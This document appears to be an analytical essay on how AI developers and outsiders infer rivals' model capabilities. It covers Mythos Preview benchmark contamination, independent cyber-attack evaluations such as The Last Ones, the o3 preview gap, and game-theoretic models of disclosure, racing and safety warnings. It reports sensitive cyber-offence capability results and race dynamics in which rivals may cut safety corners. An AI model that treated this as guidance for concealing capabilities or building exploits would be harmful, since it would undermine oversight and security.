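R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 18 comparisons in the card and found Mythos Preview ahead in 17, by a median of 13.1 points. The leads are large on coding and very long inputs, and negligible on GPQA, where every model scores near the top.

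Anthropic ran its own model but took competitors' scores from their developers' publications or public leaderboards, so most rows compare tests that different companies ran in different ways. These differences do not always favor Anthropic's model. In Anthropic's rerun of Terminal-Bench with more time, Mythos Preview scored 92.1% against GPT-5.4's 75.3%, a much wider gap than in the table.

The most serious doubt concerns memorisation, particularly on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 software repairs on which Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems in February and found 59.4% of them faulty, often because the tests required details that the task never mentioned. *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical analysis from May, calculates that these faulty problems make up at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the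 faulty ones would score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the problems that OpenAI had called faulty, possibly by remembering the published solutions.

Anthropic had checked for memorisation. It had another Claude model estimate the probability that each answer was memorised, then removed the suspect problems and scored the rest. Mythos Preview kept a large lead over Anthropic's earlier models however strict the filter. At Anthropic's preferred setting, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. But *How good is Mythos?* cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which an unreliable detector lets a model that gained only from memorisation pass the same check. The filter is decent evidence that memorisation does not explain the whole lead, but weaker evidence of how large the lead would be without it.

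A rival also has to notice which tests are missing. Anthropic said it left out MMMU-Pro, a test on images, because it had found many of the images in the training data. The card also has no scores for research-level mathematics. OpenAI reported such scores for GPT-5.5 but none for USAMO 2026, so an outsider had no shared mathematics test for comparing the two models.

### What independent testers found

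The AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. On its hardest set of short challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

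Calling Mythos Preview the "first to finish" overstates the advance. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, averaged 16 steps and reached step 28 in its best attempt. GPT-5.5, tested soon afterwards, finished in two of ten attempts, and with so few attempts, the difference between two successes and three could be chance. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

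In May the institute published a second round of results. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer checkpoint, meaning a copy saved later in training, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a harder range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Shah took this to mean that Mythos had gained new abilities since its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) has a better explanation: some testers had first received an early checkpoint, and the stronger one was the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. So for about a month, a rival relying on the best independent evidence would have underestimated the model the partners were using.

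METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also had an early version of Mythos Preview. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's tests were not hard enough to measure the model well. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the result does not show whether Mythos Preview was somewhat better than earlier models or several times better.

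METR publishes results only once a model is public, and it tells readers not to treat its results page as a complete record of the most capable models. A rival therefore can't infer anything from a model's absence from that page.

Some outside tests are less independent than others. Anthropic's system card describes a test by an unnamed outside party in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key ideas from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. But Anthropic wrote up the result, and readers cannot ask the tester about it, so it belongs with the developer's own scores.

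### OpenAI's o3, announced and released

The version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model announced in December 2024, months before anyone could buy it, was stronger than the one released later. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, within the organisers' $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified both scores using questions it had not published. OpenAI also said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

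OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch created, and it scored about 10%. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium.

OpenAI had not invented the December scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* says OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested. All the versions on sale used less computing power than the preview, and Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the product for speed and practical use. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI points out that OpenAI may have used a different set of problems from its own, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that roughly matched Epoch AI's, though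 the 25% score got the attention.

Another reason for extra caution about the FrontierMath score was that a rival could not rule out that OpenAI had trained on the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, though this does not show that OpenAI trained on them.

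A competitor could correctly infer from the December announcement that OpenAI could turn large amounts of computing into better reasoning, but would have been badly wrong to expect OpenAI to start selling a model that scored 88%. ARC Prize's independent check would not have prevented this mistake, because it confirmed the score of a system that OpenAI never sold.

### Estimating from published numbers alone

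Several outsiders predicted Mythos Preview's time horizon before METR published one. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared general capability scores with METR's results for 19 earlier models and predicted about 16 hours. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an estimate of 34.4 hours based on the SWE-bench Verified score alone, though the person who made the estimate had little confidence in it. Another LessWrong post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, converted the rise in Anthropic's own capability index into 2.86 doublings of Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, which gives 87 hours.

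All three estimates used numbers Anthropic had published, but the highest is more than five times the lowest. METR's interval rules out 87 hours but doesn't show which of the other two is more accurate. Donahue's method looks the soundest, because Donahue combined many scores and checked the relationship on past models. The 87-hour estimate extends one steep stretch of a curve, which is much riskier.

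Estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the general trend also varied. *How good is Mythos?* rebuilt Epoch AI's index from the published scores and put the model one to two months ahead, depending on which benchmarks were included. In cybersecurity, it found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Anthropic's version of the index implied a lead of five to seven months, but that was relative to a trend line drawn only through Anthropic's own models, and a competitor needs a comparison with the whole industry.

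Epoch AI came to a quite different view of cybersecurity in June, estimating that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits (working attacks on known flaws), with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

The two analyses differ largely because different tests were available for each. *How good is Mythos?*, the May analysis, relied partly on results from the early checkpoint and gave great weight to CyberGym, a benchmark on reproducing known flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is close to saturated. By June, it had results from two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which showed a clear gap between the models. The May analysis was careful, but it was probably wrong about exploits.

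How far ahead of trend a model appears also depends on the estimate of the trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and that by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The same model looks less exceptional against the faster trend. *How good is Mythos?* notes that it dated Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their general release, which makes any model announced early look further ahead than it is.

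### Partners' reports and confirmed flaws

Epoch AI collected accounts from Project Glasswing's partners, who could use the model on real software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, but it meant OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Amazon Web Services said that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models.

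Partners know things that other outsiders don't, but they are not neutral. Anthropic chose them and paid for much of their use, and security companies gain from publicity about frightening new attacks, so an unenthusiastic report is more persuasive. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received reports of five suspected flaws, of which one was confirmed as low-severity and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

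Curl was a hard test because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Epoch AI suggests that those tools had found the flaws Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. But Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that by the end of June the security company AISLE had found six of 18 newly disclosed curl flaws. Mythos Preview must have missed at least one of those six, unless they were all in code added after its search.

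Flaws that maintainers confirm are much harder to fake than praise. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws across 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. The flaws are real, but the increase does not show how much better the model was at finding them, because Anthropic's usage credits were now paying for much of the search. An older model with the same budget might have found many of them too.

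Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company AISLE tried to test this directly. It extracted the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them with open weights. All eight recognised Anthropic's main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Most failed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, but one small open model explained it fully. Many sceptics took the results as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated.

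The test was much easier than the task Mythos Preview had performed, because someone had already searched a huge codebase, picked out the faulty function and explained where its input came from. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to finding a needle in two pieces of straw. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models got hints about what to look for. Fort agrees that the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting such a flaw unaided.

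False alarms matter even more than the search. A program might have 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A model that always flags the flawed function, but also flags 1% of the sound ones, will produce about 100 false reports along with the real one. A test that includes only the flawed function cannot measure the false alarm rate.

AISLE gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. The models had found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired version. Only one model made no false reports. Ordinary sound code would probably lead to fewer false reports, because a repaired function looks so much like the faulty one.

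Fort replies that a good scanning system can narrow the search and filter out false alarms, so the system matters more than the model. That is plausible, and AISLE later tested a scanner on both flawed and repaired code in *System Over Model*. But AISLE's best evidence is the list of previously unknown flaws it has found unaided in curl and OpenSSL, which maintainers have accepted and outsiders can check.

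A competitor can infer from this that Mythos Preview's lead was clearer in turning flaws into working attacks and raising fewer false alarms than in finding flaws, since other models could already find many of them. None of the small models came up with Mythos Preview's method for delivering the FreeBSD attack, even when AISLE told them what the obstacle was.

### Prices, computing capacity and rumours

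Mythos Preview cost four to five times as much per token as GPT-5.5. That suggests the model is large and expensive to run, but Anthropic may also have charged more because it was short of computers or thought its customers would pay. A high price is also poor evidence that a model is strong. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later model in the same family, still only for vetted users, at about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

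A rival can use a developer's compute purchases to estimate how large a model the developer could train, and when. The purchases do not show whether the training worked, or how much of the capacity serves existing customers. They are most useful for ruling out huge training runs, because a developer without enough computers for one has probably not done it.

Rumours are easy to start, and a developer may start them on purpose. They are still worth acting on when the response takes few resources, because such a response needs little evidence. OpenAI lost little by putting some effort into the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that someone else had made progress, but redirecting its next big training run on the same rumour would have been reckless.

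## Deciding whether showing a capability helps or harms the developer

A developer with a strong new model can publish proof of its strength or keep quiet. Publishing proof attracts customers and investors, but it also lets rivals learn how far behind they are. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and listed companies, and can specify fairly precisely when silence works or backfires.

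### Why silence usually looks like weakness

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. A buyer who hears nothing will assume the seller had nothing good to report, so every seller with good news discloses it. The argument applies only to verifiable disclosure, meaning claims backed by evidence the audience can check, because any seller can make unsupported claims, whatever the quality of the goods.

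Suppose an AI developer's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and investors pay each developer what they expect its capability to be. If every developer stays silent, investors pay each one 50. Any developer above 50 would then rather prove its capability, since one at 80, for example, would get 80. Investors then realise that the silent developers are all between 0 and 50, and pay them only 25. Now every developer above 25 wants to prove its capability, which reduces the payment for silence to 12.5. This continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by proving its capability.

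The argument depends on investors knowing that a developer has a result to report. Suppose instead that half of all developers have not finished testing their models. Investors cannot tell these developers from ones hiding a poor result, so they value any silent developer at about 41, and a developer that scores below 41 is better off keeping quiet. A developer that scores 90 still does much better by reporting its result, so it needs some other reason to stay silent.

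### When rivals make speaking expensive

Robert Verrecchia supplied one in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Competitors can use what a company reveals, so disclosure has a cost, which his model treats as the same for every company. Suppose that cost is 20 on the scale above. If all developers below 40 stay silent, investors pay each of them the group's average value, 20. A developer at exactly 40 gets 20 whether or not it discloses, and any stronger developer does better by disclosing. Investors now take silence to mean "somewhere below 40", which is less damning than "zero". If the cost were 50 or more, no developer would disclose.

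If showing a capability causes the same loss for every developer, it deters mainly weak and middling ones. But a developer that is far ahead has more to lose from a rival's reaction than one that is barely ahead, so it is more realistic to let the loss grow with capability. Suppose a developer that shows its capability loses a share k of its value to rivals' reactions. A developer with value x then gets (1 − k)x by showing it.

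Now suppose every developer below some cutoff t stays silent. Investors pay t/2 for silence. The strongest silent developer, just below t, prefers to speak if

(1 − k)t > t/2, which means k < 1/2.

The cutoff cancels out, so when k is below one half, the strongest silent developer wants to speak, however many others are silent. Full disclosure is therefore the only possible outcome. For example, when k is 0.3 and everyone is silent, silence is worth 50, so developers above 71 would do better by speaking. Once they speak, silence is worth about 36 and the cutoff falls to 51, then to 36, and eventually to zero.

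When k is above one half, it is also stable for every developer to stay silent. With k at 0.6, a developer worth 100 gets 40 by speaking and 50 by staying silent with the rest, so even the best developer says nothing. Full disclosure is still possible, because if investors value silent developers at 0, every developer does better by speaking and getting 40% of its true value. But full disclosure is fragile. If developers worth less than 10 go silent, investors value each of them at 5. A developer worth 12 would get only 4.8 by speaking, so it goes silent too. That raises the value investors give silent developers, which leads stronger developers to go silent until nobody speaks.

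### Whether one silent developer can stay unread

How investors interpret a developer's silence therefore depends on whether its competitors publish. If they keep publishing, investors will assume the silent developer is weak. If nobody publishes, investors can infer nothing from its silence, and a very strong developer can go unnoticed.

Frontier developers publish a table of scores for nearly every important model they sell, so a launch without one would look suspicious. Few people expect regular scores for a model still in training, so silence about such a model reveals little. That may be changing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published mathematical results from unreleased models in autumn 2026. If investors come to expect such results from every leading developer, a developer that never publishes any will start to look as if it has none.

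Rivals may also interpret silence differently from investors. An investor who overvalues a silent company loses money, but a government that underestimates a silent enemy may lose a war, so it has good reason to plan for the worst. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the Manhattan Project as an example. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Germany's secrecy hid its weakness and so encouraged its enemy. An AI company worried about losing its market probably reasons somewhere between the investor and the government, so a developer that is behind can't count on silence to slow its rivals.

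### Whether the rival gives up or speeds up

So far we have treated k as given, but it depends on how rivals react to the news. They may speed up their own work (pursuit), or slow or abandon it (deterrence). Deterrence would make k negative, because the developer would gain from rivals' reaction as well as from its investors' good opinion.

A rival that hears of a breakthrough learns that the result is possible, which makes pursuing it more attractive, and that someone else is ahead, which makes pursuing it less attractive. Suppose a rival could spend 20 on a line of research, and finishing first is worth 100. Before the news, the rival thinks the research has a 30% chance of working and that, if it works, it has a 60% chance of finishing first. The news raises the first chance to 100% but lowers the second.

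| | Chance it works | Chance of finishing first if it works | Expected return, second place worth 0 | Expected return, second place worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 30% | 60% | 18 | 19.8 |
| After news of a small lead | 100% | 25% | 25 | 36.3 |
| After news of a large lead | 100% | 10% | 10 | 23.5 |

Before the news, the rival stays out because its expected return is below its cost of 20. It enters if it learns that the developer has a small lead. If it learns that the lead is large, it stays out when second place is worth nothing but enters when second place is worth 15, because it now knows that the research will lead to something it can sell. The last column is usually more realistic for AI, since several companies make money from frontier models at the same time. Only a very large lead would deter a rival that is content to come second.

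Published models emphasise one effect or the other. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which one firm's early success always helps its opponent, because it shows that the first stage is easier than feared. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) allow for both effects and, according to Ding, conclude that firms disclose a milestone when deterrence is stronger. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress makes a rival stop.

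In slides for *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2020) concludes that a firm should reveal a breakthrough at once if the research is hard, never if it is easy, and only sometimes if it is in between. The working paper of the same title (Kocourek, 2021) adds that revealing helps the firm only if research is costly and the rival has not already revealed a breakthrough of its own. Both conditions make sense, because a rival saves a lot by abandoning costly research, and one that has just announced its own breakthrough is unlikely to give up when another firm announces one.

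Ding assumes the opposite reaction. In that model, the rival has already planned its research and is deciding whether to do it sooner. Learning that a competitor has advanced makes hurrying more valuable, for example because a big contract is still open. Ding notes that the effect would reverse if the lead were insurmountable. The two camps therefore disagree less about economics than about whether the rival in a given race can still catch up and whether it doubted that the research would work. A rival that had no such doubts learns only that it is behind, which may still make it hurry but gives it no new reason to expect its research to succeed.

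Very large rewards for winning can also discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs, as Kim and Poggi (2025) find in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*. A developer that expects its next model to be extremely profitable will worry more about helping a rival build a comparable one first.

A company that proves its strength may also teach its rival something. Anton and Yao, in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, study an innovator that signals a strong capability by disclosing technical knowledge. AI developers can largely avoid this trade-off, because a computer-checked proof or an independently run benchmark shows what a model can do without revealing how the developer trained it.

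### How long a lead lasts

If rivals usually catch up quickly, a developer can't expect to deter them. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how fast model versions lose business on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing one line of text. They followed 62 frontier versions, defined as those in the top tenth for capability when released.

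After its first few weeks on sale, the median frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. A year later it had about 4% of that share left. Newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The half-life was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and there was no decline in translation.

These figures measure lost business, not how long a rival needs to match a model's scores. Customers may leave for a slightly weaker but much cheaper model. OpenRouter's customers also switch unusually easily, and large companies that have built a model into their own systems probably switch more slowly. Even so, rivals seem able to catch up with a lead in models on sale, which favours pursuit.

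The 12-week half-life also gives a rough estimate of k. If a version's value is the total share of revenue it earns over its life, and publishing its results leads rivals to cut the half-life from 12 weeks to 10, the version loses a sixth of its value, so k is about 0.17. Allowing for the marketplace's rapid growth during the version's first year raises the loss to nearly a quarter. For k to reach one half, rivals would have to cut the half-life to between six and eight weeks. A table of scores seems unlikely to have that much effect, particularly for a model on public sale, which rivals can test whether or not its developer publishes anything.

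Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version loses 96% of its value in a year, while the capability its developer carries into later versions loses only about 40% to 50%. Disclosing methods that help a rival copy the underlying research therefore threatens an asset that keeps its value much longer. This fits Anthropic's decision to publish Mythos Preview's scores but not the research behind them.

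There is little evidence of how fast rivals react just to hearing about a capability. GPT-5.5 came out soon after the Mythos Preview announcement, but OpenAI must have done most of the work on it beforehand, so the short interval doesn't measure how much the announcement sped OpenAI up.

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes rumour

A better test came in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour. The problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can speed up without limit in a finite time, according to the standard equations of fluid motion. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.

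OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began training a new internal model on 28 August, and that the model was soon performing far better than its predecessors. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. That same day, they started using the new model on every Millennium problem still open and a few other problems.

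About 100 copies of the model worked together for around 50 hours and solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began, a group of roughly 10,000 copies solved the problem by showing that the equations can break down. Producing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours.

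The whole effort used about 300 billion output tokens, which would cost $12 million at the $40 per million that OpenAI later charged for GPT-6.2 Astra. The internal model had no list price and OpenAI's own costs were surely different, but the figure gives an idea of how cheaply a leading developer can follow up a rumour about mathematics.

The rumour was also partly wrong. It concerned Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after finishing, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement. So a false report that a problem had been solved helped bring about its solution. A rival needs only to believe that something is feasible, and a developer that says nothing cannot stop others from exaggerating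 its progress.

The rumour didn't deter OpenAI, even though mathematicians give most of the credit for a proof to whoever finds it first. News of success on one problem makes similar problems look more promising, and nobody had yet claimed the others, so OpenAI aimed at all of them.

It is hard to say how much the rumour mattered, because OpenAI also cites the sudden improvement in its own model as a cause. OpenAI might well have tried the model on famous problems within weeks anyway, but it started the same day, which suggests that the rumour at least affected the timing.

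Buckmaster's account differs. According to Scientific American, he said that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and that after learning of the pair's work it concentrated on "forcing", the use of an outside force, which mathematicians often ignore in this problem. If so, OpenAI got a hint about the method as well as news of a success, and the hint may have been more useful. OpenAI says that it assigned separate groups to all the official versions of the problem, with and without a force, and that neither its researchers nor the model saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but concedes that it cannot rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a wider question of trust for scientists who use AI companies'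 tools on unpublished work.

Public releases can also prompt rivals to try to catch up. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared an internal "code red" and moved resources away from planned products. Neither case is an example of a leading developer giving up because a competitor was ahead. Decisions to give up attract less publicity, though, so deterrence is probably more common than it appears.

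### Races in which knowledge changes the danger

A rival that speeds up may also cut corners on safety, and a serious accident could harm the whole industry, including the developer that showed the capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even their own.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves everyone with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1,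 losing is as bad as a disaster.

When all capabilities are public and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.3, where s is the leader's safety level. This gives it an expected payoff of about s − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = 0.3/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose before the second team would do better by trying to win. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. With a lead of 0.8, that falls to 20%.

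The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but a leading developer can hardly avoid learning what its own model can do, so the last two columns of the table are more relevant. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When everything is public, two strong teams that discover they are close will also take large risks. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge in the first row, but safer in the last, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

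Emery-Xu and colleagues object that the team with the highest score always wins, although research involves luck. In their two-player version, the chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the better-placed player wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

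When m is low, cutting corners gains a player little, and public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with very hostile players, in which public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once m passes about 6. As m grows without limit, their model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues. The two models therefore give the same result when a tiny lead decides the race, but the later paper shows that the warning against openness does not apply to every race.

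Today's AI market does not look like such a race, given how often the leading model changes, but a race to build a system that gave its owner a permanent advantage might. Developers disagree about whether they are racing to build such a system, so they may reasonably disagree about how dangerous it is to reveal that their capabilities are nearly equal.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases from history.

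| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | South Africa's nuclear weapons: little reaction from rivals | US–Soviet missile race: rapid build-up |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: rapid response | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: most states do not compete |

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States had been in no hurry, but it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off an arms race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up the missile race. But by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

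The United States seems to have hurried after both Sputnik and the Soviet missile boasts because it thought, correctly, that it could catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims, but that is hard to believe, because Sputnik was proof and they hurried anyway. For an AI developer, the missile race is mainly a warning against bluffing, since the Soviet Union's boast brought on a competition that it didn't have the missiles to meet.

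Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard close behind a very hostile leader will use a technology before it is safe, whereas a weak laggard will not. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and they took more risks when they fell behind and fewer when they were ahead. This finding comes from exploratory analysis, and each player's risks affected only that player. But if executives behave at all similarly, a developer that advertises its lead may make itself more careful and its rivals less so.

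In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other over time, and they favour openness. Each firm can change its development speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race at full speed. If it is high, they pace themselves, waiting for safety research to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Ding mentions another recent model of what AI rivals can observe, by Biais, Landier and Vives.

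Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose both firms are advancing at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed. If it can hide its progress for six weeks, which is how long Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it, it gains three weeks of full-speed work. If it can hide its progress for six months, it gains three months of full-speed work.

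The question became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. A developer that wants its competitors to hold back must continually show them that it is holding back too. Occasional announcements of impressive results are not enough, because rivals learn from them what the developer achieved some time ago but not what it is training now.

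## Warning about a dangerous capability when rivals are listening

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own AI model may want to warn the people who can defend against it. But a public warning also reaches rivals, who may conclude that the developer has made progress and hurry to catch up. In November 2026, Ding published a model of when rivals will react this way and which developers will keep quiet as a result.

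### The developer, the defenders and the rival

In the model, two AI developers compete. One runs a safety evaluation and learns whether its AI has a dangerous capability and whether its own research has passed an important milestone. Its rival can't see either result. A developer that has passed the milestone is "advanced", though its rival can still catch up. Advanced developers are more likely to find a dangerous capability, but others find them too.

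A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger is real but contains no test scores or methods. A developer that has found no such capability cannot fake a warning. Preparing a warning also takes time and money, for example to have outsiders confirm the finding or to remove details that would help attackers, and only the developer knows how much.

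Defenders respond to a warning by patching software or tightening access, which makes an accident less likely. The rival sees only whether there was a warning. It either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, perhaps by starting a training run early. The rival gains more from accelerating if the developer is advanced, because the rival then has more to lose by waiting. But a confirmed danger makes accelerating riskier, since rushed research could cause an accident that would hurt the whole industry.

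Ding illustrates the model with these numbers, in arbitrary units:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the evaluation finds a dangerous capability | 20% |
| q | Chance that a developer with such a finding is advanced | 70% |
| q₀ | Chance that a developer without one is advanced | 10% |
| b | What a warning is worth to the developer, before any costs | 4 |
| K_H, K_L | Loss to an advanced developer, or to any other, if the rival accelerates | 3, 1 |
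| u | How sure the rival must be that the developer is advanced before accelerating pays | 60% |

The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The rival gains 10 from accelerating if the developer is advanced and nothing otherwise. Accelerating costs it 3, or 6 if the danger is real.

With no news, the rival sees a 22% chance that the developer is advanced. It expects to gain 2.2 and lose 3.6 by accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule. If it knew only that the developer had a dangerous finding, it would expect to gain 7 and lose 6, so it would accelerate. It would break even at a 60% chance, where the gain and loss would both be 6.

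### Why advanced developers stay silent more often

Suppose the rival accelerates after 60.6% of warnings. An advanced developer then expects to lose 1.8 to pursuit when it warns, and any other developer only 0.6. Since a warning is worth 4, an advanced developer gives one only if it would lose less than 2.2 by preparing it, while others accept a loss of up to 3.4. Of the advanced developers with a dangerous finding, 18.2% report it, compared with 28.3% of the others. If the loss from preparing the warning is 3, only a developer that is not advanced will warn, even when an advanced one holds the same evidence.

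An advanced developer can hide a dangerous finding by staying silent, because 80% of developers here have nothing to report and it looks just like them. This differs from general disclosure theory, where silence often looks like weakness.

The rival knows that advanced developers warn less often and takes this into account. Of 1,000 developers with a dangerous finding, 700 are advanced, and about 127 of those warn. About 85 of the other 300 warn. So 60% of warnings come from advanced developers, which is exactly the rival's break-even point.

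If the rival never accelerated, a third of advanced developers and a third of the others would warn. Advanced developers would then send 70% of the warnings, so the rival would benefit from accelerating. If the rival always accelerated, only 8.3% of advanced developers would warn, compared with 25% of the others. The advanced share of warnings would fall to 44%, and the rival would no longer benefit from accelerating. Neither pattern can last, so the rival accelerates some of the time.

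Companies do not decide on training runs at random, so Ding's appendix includes a more natural version of the model, in which the rival's cost of accelerating varies and the developer does not know that cost. The developer therefore cannot predict whether a warning will lead the rival to pursue the capability. The main results change little.

### The condition for pursuit

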